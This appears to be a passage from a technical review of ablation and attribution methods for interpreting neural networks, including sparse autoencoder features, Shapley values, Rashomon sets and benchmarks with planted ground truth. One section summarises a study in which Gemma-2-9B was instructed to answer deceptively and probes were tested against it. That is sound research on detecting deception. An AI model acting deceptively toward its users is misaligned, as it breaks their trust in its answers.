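Ordinary reviews don't come with a list of the features that matter, so a low correlation could mean that the scores are bad or that the test is insensitive. To tell these apart, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences that differed by a known change in sentiment. They made the change by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

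They then checked whether the attribution scores could be used to identify the features whose activations had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen comparison feature. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores | Word inserted | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Averaged scores, all three methods | 0.792 | 0.509 |
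| Raw probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The scores detected inserted sentiment but not deleted sentiment. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may spread small changes across many features, each too small to detect. The design could also explain the result. The inserted clause was always at the end of the sentence, close to the token where the methods read the features, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. The scores also describe the edited sentence, in which a feature that responded to the deleted word may no longer be active.

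Even the success with insertions is less specific than it looks, because the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, did exactly as well as local SHAP. The inserted clauses may have changed features that tend to have high scores anyway.

### Features a probe reads and features a model uses

A probe can be accurate because it reads information that the language model contains but does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

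The researchers ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
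|---|---|
| Chosen by match with the probe and by activity | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Top of the probe list | 6.1% |
| Top of the sensitivity list | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Every ranked set beat the random one, but this was an easy test because the random sets matched the ranked ones only in number of features, not in how active those features were. The differences between the ranked sets are more informative, and they do not simply reflect how much the researchers removed: the top probe features made up 13.9% of the size of the layer's activations, and the features high on both lists only 5.7%.

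Removing the whole direction that the probe found changed 18.1% of the model's answers. But it was a mistake to assume that the features most closely aligned with that direction were responsible for its effect.

When the researchers removed the 16 features that were high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The removal made "False" more likely but didn't make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

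Removing more features did not always have a larger effect. The share of changed answers rose to 31% when the top 96 shared features were removed, then fell to 10% at 126. The lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them partly canceled the earlier effect. A small effect from removing a large set can therefore result from several large effects that offset one another.

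### Why activity and ablation can give different answers

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains mathematically why a feature's activity may not predict the effect of removing it. An *activation score*, such as a correlation or a regression slope, measures how a feature varies with the output across ordinary prompts.

Janzing and colleagues' example of a model that ignores one of two equal inputs also applies to features. A regression on the ignored feature's activation gives a slope of 1, but ablating that feature has no effect.

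More prompts of the same kind would not help. Suppose the output is really x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) for some number c. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal on these prompts, the second term is zero and the output doesn't depend on c. But setting only x₁ to zero lowers the output by cx₁, which could be large or small, positive or negative, depending on c. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention changes a model's activations in a way that ordinary prompts never do, we cannot determine its effect by observing the model on those prompts, unless we already know something about how the model responds.

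Researchers who can see inside the model can instead estimate the effect of ablating a feature by multiplying the model's gradient for that feature by the amount removed. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this estimate and a regression's prediction has exactly three sources.

A feature's regression slope can differ from the effect of ablating it because other things change along with the feature, as in the example of two equal features. The regression may also read the feature only at the last token, while the ablation removes it everywhere. If the model's response is curved, the average slope across prompts can also differ from the model's sensitivity near any one of them.

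The remaining source of error is that a feature may be active when the model is not sensitive to it. For example, a feature might have an activation of 2 on a prompt where the sensitivity is 0, and an activation of 0 on a prompt where the sensitivity is 1. Multiplying the average activation (1) by the average sensitivity (0.5) predicts a drop of 0.5, but removing the feature has no effect on either prompt.

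The experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. Among single-feature ablations that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression's figures look worse than guessing partly because it often predicted zero for features that were inactive at the last token, which counted as wrong.

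Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They selected this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

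They also chose sets of up to 10 features and removed them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient estimates had larger effects than those chosen by correlations, rank tests or regression in every combination of model and task. They also did better than sets chosen by the more elaborate method that produced the Turkish ranking in three of the four models. The experiment did not include random sets.

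Gradient estimates are limited too, because they describe the effects of small changes. They became inaccurate for most features when Guo and colleagues steered by five times the largest activation they had observed. They may also predict the size of an effect better than its direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M. The size of a gradient-based estimate had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of the measured effect, but only 0.354 with a measure of whether the signs agreed.

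### When the effect depends on the autoencoder

Instead of estimating each feature's effect, researchers can ablate each feature and rank them all by the damage. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that even this ranking can mislead. They trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting values and looked for features that appeared in more than one. In five of the ten models, 44 to 48 of the 50 most damaging features had no close match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

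They traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, which make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce this direction with one feature, or with several features that each point partly in other directions but whose errors cancel when added together. Different training runs produce different combinations. Removing one feature from a combination leaves errors in the others that no longer cancel, which can do a lot of damage even if the removed feature represents nothing in particular.

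Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs and added it back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another SAE from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Without this correction, a feature could easily beat random ones because of an accident in the SAE's training. GPT-2 was among the worst affected, which is a reason to be cautious about Xie and Al-Moubayed's results, although Delisle and Tan did not test the same SAE. The problem did not appear in Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, where 87% and 92% of the top features had matches.

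Two features with matching directions may still have different effects when removed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another sparse autoencoder, removed each separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

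The pass rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so the matches were far better than chance. But in the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 closely matched pairs failed. Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. An engineer who learns that removing a feature changes a decision should therefore check whether the result holds with a second SAE.

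### Why do the results differ?

The number of features removed explains part of the difference. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied eight hand-picked features in a network that identifies aircraft from photographs. Some responded to recognizable parts, such as landing gear or passenger windows. Removing one of the chosen features throughout an image lowered the score for the correct aircraft by only 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for a random feature, and changed none of the predictions.

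Blurring the part of the image that activated the feature, along with its surroundings, had a much larger effect than removing the feature alone. It lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random region lowered the score by 1.1 and changed 4.5% of predictions. A blur affects many features at once, whereas removing only one may have left the network with other evidence for the same aircraft.

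| Study | Model | How features were chosen | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Active on most examples | Random sets with similar activity | More damage in all 12 cases |
| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models | Respond to one word | Random features of similar strength | More damage in 178 of 208 layer tests |
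| Xie and Al-Moubayed | GPT-2 Small | Attribution scores from probes | Measured effects of 116 features | Weak for importance, near zero for direction |
| *Decodability is Not Causality* | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Match with a probe, sensitivity, or both | Random sets of the same size | 5% to 18% of answers changed, against 1% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-2, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient times amount removed | Other rankings, no random sets | Larger effects than correlation or regression |
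| Delisle and Tan | Ten language models | Measured ablation damage | Matches in other SAEs | Top features often unique to one SAE |
| Sharma | Aircraft classifier | Picked by hand | Random features | Larger drop, but no predictions changed |

Whether a ranking accounts for a feature's activity also matters. The sensitivity list in *Decodability is Not Causality* used the gradient without the feature's activation, so a feature that was almost never active could rank high. This list did about as badly as the probe list, which also left out activity. Guo and colleagues' estimate multiplies the gradient by the amount removed, which probably explains much of its success.

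Some of the random controls were stricter than others. Hoang and colleagues measured their 2.6-point difference in the sequence task against features of similar activity, while Sharma's random features may often have been inactive. A small margin over active features can therefore be better evidence than a large margin over inactive ones.

Xie and Al-Moubayed may also have found weak correlations partly because of the output they measured. They did not instruct GPT-2 to judge the reviews, and its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved the wrong way in about a quarter of the edited sentences. Hoang and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks the model had just performed correctly, which made damage much easier to detect.

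## Why does the evidence a model uses not reveal the cause of what it predicts?

Removing a feature group changes a diagnostic model's input but not the condition being diagnosed. The best evidence for a diagnosis can therefore be something that did not cause the condition.

Suppose a bug in the code for training a language model affects some training runs. The bug inflates the attention scores, which control how much each word draws on the others, and this lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 70%. It also slows each training step, but that has no effect on accuracy. A separate diagnostic model uses 12 groups of measurements from each run to predict whether the run has the bug. Only two of the groups are informative.

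| Measurement | Average in healthy runs | Average in faulty runs | Standard deviation within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Step time | 200 ms | 220 ms | 5 ms |

The fault shifts the attention score by one standard deviation and step time by four, so step time is much the clearer signal. If half of all runs are faulty, and the noise is normally distributed and independent between the two measurements, the best possible diagnostic model computes

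L = 0.5(s − 11) + 0.8(t − 210),

where s is the attention score and t is the step time in milliseconds. It then reports a fault with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L)). For a typical faulty run, the attention score adds 0.5 to L and step time adds 8, so an explanation would give step time 94% of the credit.

The removal test supports that explanation. Replacing step time with its average of 210 ms lowers the diagnostic model's accuracy from 98% to 69%. Removing the attention score lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points, and removing any of the other ten groups does not lower it. But an engineer who concluded that slow steps were causing the damage would choose the wrong repair. The next table shows how three repairs would change a typical faulty run.

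| Repair | Attention score | Step time | Task accuracy | Reported probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 220 ms | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| Move to a faster machine | 12 | 200 ms | 70% | Under 0.1% |
| Rescale the attention scores | 10 | 220 ms | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Correct the code | 10 | 200 ms | 80% | Under 0.1% |

The faster machine makes the warning disappear without repairing anything. Rescaling the attention scores restores the accuracy, but the warning remains.

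DEFault++ also measures step time, as part of a feature group called training dynamics. Jahan and colleagues warn that a high score for a group like this, which describes the whole training run, is only supporting evidence and doesn't identify the faulty component.

### Symptoms, proxies and common causes

Step time is a *symptom* of the coding mistake, because the mistake affects it. Step time and the lost accuracy have a *common cause*, which is the mistake. The inflated attention score is also a symptom of the mistake, but it is a cause of the lost accuracy. Whether a group is a cause therefore depends on which outcome the engineer wants to explain.

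Because of the common cause, observing a step time is not the same as setting it. Runs that take 220 ms per step average about 70% task accuracy. If the engineer slowed every run to 220 ms, average accuracy would stay at 75%, because half the runs would still be healthy.

A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for something the model doesn't measure directly. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan mentions a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. A less obvious case is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records but had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine checkups, the number of tests didn't help distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks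 doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. Ordering a test doesn't cause disease, but removing the test records could still harm the predictions more than removing random records.

### Equally accurate models can use different evidence

Suppose the coding mistake also raises memory use by four standard deviations. A diagnostic model that uses only step time and another that uses only memory use would both be 97.7% accurate. Removing step time would ruin the first model's predictions and leave the second's unchanged. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model, even though neither step time nor memory use lowers the language model's accuracy. These explanations differ because they describe separate models, whereas researchers have also found alternative circuits inside a single network.

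Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measured how large such disagreements can be. They define a model's *reliance* on a group as

reliance = average error with the group scrambled / ordinary average error,

where scrambling gives each example the group's values from another example. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues then look for the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type that are almost as accurate as a reference model. They call this collection a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

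They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They used the records of 3,373 defendants in Florida to study models that predict the COMPAS score itself, allowing each model an error up to about 10% above the reference model's.

| Group | Reliance of the reference model | Range in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
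| Age, prior record and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Models with accuracy similar to the reference model's could differ widely in how much they rely on race and sex. One could ignore them, while another could have an error that rises by as much as 56% when they are scrambled. An analyst who examined only the reference model would conclude that race and sex hardly matter. The range of reliance across the whole set of models is more informative about COMPAS than one model is, provided that the set includes a model that relies on each feature group as much as COMPAS does. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that existing importance measures computed over such sets can be unstable.

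Even if all the models relied on the same group, that wouldn't show that the group is a cause, either. If step time were the only clear signal of the coding mistake, every accurate diagnostic model would have to use it, but speeding up the steps would not fix the mistake.

### True to the model or true to the data?

When features are correlated, researchers also disagree about how to divide the credit among them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of Shapley value, both calculated from the model's average output when only some of the features are known. The *interventional* version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between them, while the *observational* version fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. Chen and colleagues call the first true to the model and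 the second true to the data.

One of their examples is the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, both versions give scores of 1, 2 and 3. Now let x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, and assume that all three features are normally distributed. The interventional scores stay the same, but the observational scores become

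1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2.

The two versions therefore differ whenever ρ is not zero. At a correlation of 1, x₂ and x₃ each get an observational score of 2.5, although the model gives them different weights.

The input that the model ignored in Janzing and colleagues' example received observational credit, and the same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. It still received observational credit because it was correlated with features the model used.

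Janzing and colleagues consider crediting an unused feature a mistake and the interventional version correct in general. Chen and colleagues think the choice between versions depends on the purpose. Credit for an unused feature could reveal, for example, that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive trait that its developers deliberately left out. The interventional version also tests the model on off-distribution inputs, as ordinary removal tests do. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

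Chen and colleagues support each side of their position with an experiment. In the first, they predicted loan defaults and set up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages. Choosing features by the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than choosing them by the observational ranking. This result is almost automatic, as it would be in a removal test on a linear probe. A lower predicted risk could help an applicant get the loan without making a default less likely.

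The second experiment used gene activity from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was sparse, and a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational scores put more of the 40 true causes near the top of the ranking than interventional scores did. Interventional scores did about as well when Chen and colleagues switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the observational scores took six hours.

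The gene experiment shows that spreading credit can help researchers find causes that a sparse model left out. But the simulation made this easier, because all the causes were among the measured genes and no gene was a symptom of the drug response. The step-time example guarantees neither condition. For a typical faulty run, the interventional scores are 8 for step time and 0.5 for the attention score. The observational scores are about 7.3 and 1.2, so step time still gets most of the credit.

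*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a third version that accounts for causal relations among the features. However, when two features are correlated only because of a common cause, this version's scores are the same as the interventional ones, so step time would again get 8. All three versions divide up the diagnostic model's output, which depends mostly on step time.

Interventional scores don't depend on the causal relations among the real things the inputs represent. The diagnostic model's scores would be the same if slow steps did lower accuracy, so the engineer can't use the scores to find out whether they do.

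### Sullivan's argument about the missing link

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning the cause of what a model predicts is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain. People often blame the complexity of neural networks instead.

Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer. The evidence connecting Deep Patient's patterns to disease is weaker, because nobody knows why some of them precede it. The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay person from a straight one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers suggested that this supported a theory about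 prenatal hormones, but many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that opacity, which is similar in all three networks, cannot explain why we learn so much more from the first than from the third.

A feature can be strongly linked to what a model predicts without causing it. For example, a mole's appearance is a symptom of cancer, and the network is informative because doctors know what the symptom means.

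Critics reply that although the comparison shows that links matter, it doesn't show that opacity is unimportant. Sullivan argued that a scientist can use a climate model without knowing how its software computes factorials. The critics answer that we know what a factorial is, whereas nobody can briefly state the function that a large trained network computes. In their view, a scientist might learn from such a network that a disease is predictable, and get ideas about what to investigate next, without being able to explain the disease.

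In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a response to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan acknowledges that machine learning differs notably from traditional modeling in starting from data instead of a theory or hypothesis. Jensen (2025) says in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that other writers commonly share the view that link uncertainty is a serious obstacle to understanding.

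The step-time example supports Sullivan's main point. The diagnostic model is a formula with two terms, so it isn't opaque, but the formula doesn't show what lowers the language model's accuracy. The critics also have a point, because an engineer cannot investigate the link between a feature and the outcome without first knowing which features the model uses. Ablation can help identify those features.

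### Could the named groups still be causes?

Even when a model's training data comes from controlled experiments, the evidence the model uses doesn't reveal the cause of what it predicts. Jahan and colleagues planted each fault in DEFault++'s training data deliberately, changing one thing at a time and comparing the faulty run with clean runs that used the same random seeds. This kind of experiment shows that the fault changed the measurements, but not whether one measurement affected another. Planting the coding mistake would raise step time by 20 ms, raise the attention score by 2, and lower accuracy by 10 points. All three results would look the same whether or not the slower steps caused the drop in accuracy. To find out, the engineer would have to change step time alone.

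Jahan and colleagues draw the same distinction when they consider their fault labels causal by construction but say the diagnostic model learns statistical associations. They also kept only the 2,778 of 4,096 planted faults that measurably hurt performance. A measurement that merely accompanies poor performance may therefore look more useful for diagnosis in their data than it would for faults in general.

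A model can also be very accurate without having found the real causes. In the example, the diagnostic model that relies mostly on step time, a symptom, is right 98% of the time. A model that used only the attention score, the one measurement that affects the language model's accuracy, would be right 69% of the time. In a real case, Chen and colleagues' mortality model was moderately accurate, but a larger waist and higher blood pressure *lowered* its predicted risk of death. Few doctors would conclude from this that increasing either one would help a patient.

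Testing accuracy under new conditions is more informative. If the company moved every run to a machine that saved 20 ms per step, the diagnostic model would miss about 97% of faults, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 52%. This would show that the model relies on a symptom that predicts faults only under some conditions. But a symptom can also be reliable under all conditions, as vibration might be for worn bearings, so a model that passes the test may still be relying on a symptom rather than a cause.

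Fisher and colleagues prove a result that shows what else a causal reading requires. It concerns a treatment that each person either receives or doesn't, and it has three conditions:

- The model gives the true average outcome for every combination of treatment and background characteristics.
- Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it.
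- People of every background have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it.

The model's reliance on the treatment then depends on the size of the treatment's effect, how much that effect varies between people, how common the treatment is, and how unpredictable the outcome remains, so it doesn't directly measure the effect. Treating slow steps as the "treatment" would violate the second condition, because the coding mistake both slows a run and lowers its accuracy.

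A diagnosis can help someone repair a fault even if it gets the cause wrong. In a study that Jahan and colleagues ran with developers, the participants chose the right repair more often with DEFault++'s diagnosis than without it, even in scenarios where the tool named the wrong root cause. For some purposes that help is enough, since a developer who wants to know where to look may not care whether a clue is a cause or a symptom. The developers saw the fault category, the predicted cause and the feature groups together, so we can't tell from the study how much the groups contributed.

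The developers also knew how these models work. A developer who saw step time at the top of the explanation could look into what was slowing the steps and find the coding mistake. Someone without that knowledge might buy a faster machine instead, and the diagnostic model would then detect no problem even though the mistake was still there.

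## What ground truth would test a causal claim?

A ground truth is an answer that researchers know independently of an explanation, so they can score the explanation against it. Jahan and colleagues know which fault they planted in each training run, and can therefore check DEFault++'s diagnoses. They can't check its explanations the same way, because their labels don't specify which feature groups should explain a fault.

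One of the real bugs they tested shows why this matters. The bug was in the step that computes queries and keys, the vectors that a transformer compares to get its attention scores. DEFault++ named the right root cause but ranked the attention-score group first. That could be a mistake, since the bug was elsewhere, or a correct account of how the damage spread. A ground truth for explanations would have to answer three separate questions:

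- Which groups does the fault change?
- Which of those groups carry its effect on the model's behavior?
- Which groups does the diagnostic model use?

The three answers differ in the earlier example of a coding mistake. The mistake changes both the attention score and step time, but only the change in attention score lowers accuracy, and the diagnostic model relies mostly on step time. To test a causal claim, researchers need to know which change lowers accuracy. They also need to know which features the model uses, or they can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the explanation or from the model it describes.

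### Planting features in the data

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made 100,000 images by pasting 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good attribution method should therefore give a dog more credit in the first network than in the second. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

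Yang and Kim claim to know only the relative importance of the objects, not how much a dog matters to either network. They also established that importance by removing the objects, so their benchmark isn't a fully independent check on removal tests.

They tried to control importance more finely by adding a dog to every image of one kind of scene, then two, and so on up to all ten. The more kinds of scene the dog appeared in, the less it should help to identify any of them. Removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when it appeared in one to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance therefore dropped suddenly instead of gradually, which makes it a poor standard for scores that are meant to be precise.

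Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to force a network to use what they planted. They first weakened the original evidence by keeping each image's label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. With two classes, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

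max(r, 1 − r).

At r = 0.5, the original picture contains no information about the label, so any network that has accuracy well above 50% must be using the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, and 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. With 200 test images, a network that was guessing would do that well less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. A correct explanation of these networks should put nearly all its credit inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, with 69% of its credit inside the altered regions. Random scores would have put 40% there, since the regions covered 40% of the image on average.

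The correct region must include every place where an alteration could have appeared. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognize the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including Yang and Kim's, could count a correct explanation of such a network as wrong.

### When a network ignores what was planted

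Planting several useful features doesn't guarantee that a network will use them all. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had a circle in each place. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers showed it the shapes separately, it was 100% accurate on the edge shapes but only 50% accurate on the central ones. An explanation that credited the central shapes would have matched the planted features but misdescribed the network. Training on two images is an extreme case, but it shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough to tell which features a network uses.

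Zhang and colleagues list Zhou and colleagues' dataset among those with this weakness, but the criticism applies to it only in part. Relabeling guarantees that an accurate network uses something inside the altered region. It doesn't show which part the network uses, and one corner of a watermark might be enough. Credit outside the region isn't always a mistake either, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score, and the background could shift the scores a little without changing any answers.

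### Designing the network too

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network reports which color covers the most pixels in an image. Its basic part checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I(x > i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such check from another detects a single exact number, and combining three of these detectors, for red, green and blue, detects a single exact color. Later layers count the matching pixels. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Every pixel in a colored patch counts equally and the background doesn't count at all, so the researchers know the correct explanation pixel by pixel.

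They used this network to measure how much a poor choice of filler matters. Integrated gradients passed their test when its starting image was the true background color, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), a common default. An error of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255 made a good method look unfaithful.

To test the removal tests, they also ranked attribution methods by how well each found the pixels that support the answer, and compared this ranking with those from three tests that change pixels and measure the network's response. They repeated the comparison with a version of the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, as a trained network might.

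| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, ordinary network | With unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Add the highest-scoring pixels first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Remove the highest-scoring pixels first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Remove random pixels and compare the drop with their total score | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Of the three tests, removing the highest-scoring pixels first is the closest to the engineer's test. This pixel-removal test ranked the methods only moderately well, even when the network had no trouble with unfamiliar inputs. The comparison covers a limited number of methods, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but all three tests became less reliable when unfamiliar colors disturbed the network.

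It is easier to show that an attribution method is unreliable by testing it on a hand-built network than to show that it is reliable, because a method that works on a network built to count colors may fail on a trained one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not build any transformers.

Compilers can do something similar for transformers. Tracr, released in 2023, translates a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what job each component does. The two hard-coded circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests were of this kind. Compiled weights look little like trained ones. To narrow that gap, InterpBench's developers (2024) trained transformers until swapping internal values had the effects that a chosen circuit predicts. These networks have a known mechanism as well as a known list of important features, so researchers can also use them to test the claims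 about internal steps that ablation leaves open.

### Regions that cannot matter

Guaranteeing that a feature has no influence is sometimes easier than finding out how much influence it has. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each one its own classifier. They cut every connection between a classifier and the other three photographs, so any credit an attribution method gave those three for that classifier's output had to be wrong.

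In one test, two images of the same class, such as two dogs of one breed, occupied opposite corners of the input, and only one could affect the output. Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a late layer to highlight regions, highlighted both. It marked where objects of that class appeared rather than what the classifier had used. On an ordinary image, nobody could have distinguished this error from a correct explanation.

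Gradient methods did almost perfectly, but this was nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. When every photograph could influence the output, the same methods put positive scores outside the right photograph nearly as often as inside it, at least when they scored pixels directly. Some of those scores may have been correct, since a network can respond to a similar animal in another corner. Rao and colleagues also note that their test doesn't measure how well a method distributes scores within the right photograph.

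### Grammars with known interactions

Formal grammars let researchers plant a relationship between features instead of a single important feature. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to recognize strings that follow a rule. In the simplest case, the first two letters had to match and the rest were random. A second set of strings used nested brackets, such as "([])", in which every opening bracket needs a partner. The networks reached 100% accuracy, which is strong evidence that they had learned the rule but doesn't prove how they applied it.

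The researchers then tested whether removing pairs of symbols could identify the pairs that the rule connects. They scored each method by the true pair's average rank, where 1 is the strongest interaction and chance would give about 0.5.

| What replaced the removed pair | Matching letters | Nested brackets | Real sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Symbols from valid strings | 1.00 | 0.92 | Not tested |
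| Symbols drawn together from ordinary text or strings | Not reported | 0.94 | 0.49 |

With matching letters, the same ablation method was either perfect or no better than chance, depending on the filler.

The perfect score is also odd. Suppose a valid string begins with "aa". Replacing both letters with the first two letters of another valid string, such as "bb", leaves the string valid, so the network's score shouldn't drop. Replacing the first and fifth letters usually breaks the rule. So the true pair should cause the smallest drop, yet Jumelet and Zuidema define the strongest interaction as the largest drop. The published perfect score seems to make sense only if the ranking ran in the opposite direction from the formula. The example also shows that replacing a group that is essential to a decision can cause no drop if the replacement satisfies the same rule.

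The best filler also changed with the task. Zeros were the worst choice for brackets but worked fairly well for real English sentences, where symbols drawn from ordinary text did no better than chance. For the English sentences, the network was a language model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The test assumed that each word should interact most with the word it depends on grammatically, but nobody knows whether the model works that way. Jumelet and Zuidema accept that either the earlier results didn't carry over or the model used grammar less than they expected.

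### A feature that matches the truth but never responds

Researchers who know the correct feature may still not know what intervening on it will do. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to represent 32 known features in 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them, so Bal knew the true direction of each of those 22. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the network's activations and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, where 1 means the two lie along the same line.

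The better SAE recovared all 22 features. But two of the matching SAE features, despite similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never became active in 500 examples that contained the true feature, so removing them did nothing. The same happened for 3 of the 18 features recovered by an SAE that Bal had deliberately made worse. The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 best matches, including those with similarities below 0.90.

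This happened because the network saved space by storing some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single feature for the whole line, but this kind of SAE feature can be active only on the positive side, so removing it had no effect on the true feature on the negative side. When Bal forced the SAE feature to a negative value, the output for that true feature rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Someone who only removed the SAE feature would therefore conclude that it was irrelevant, even though steering it controls the output very precisely.

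Bal found one similar case in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Of 83 concepts, only 7 had a match even at a looser cutoff of 0.5, and one of those 7 matches never became active when the concept was present. The main results come from one small network and one training run per SAE, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The results still show that a useful ground truth has to include the expected effect of each intervention as well as the correct feature.

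| Ground truth | What researchers know | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim's pasted objects | Objects matter more to one network than to another | How much they matter to either |
| Zhou and colleagues' altered images | An accurate network uses the altered region | Which part of the region it uses |
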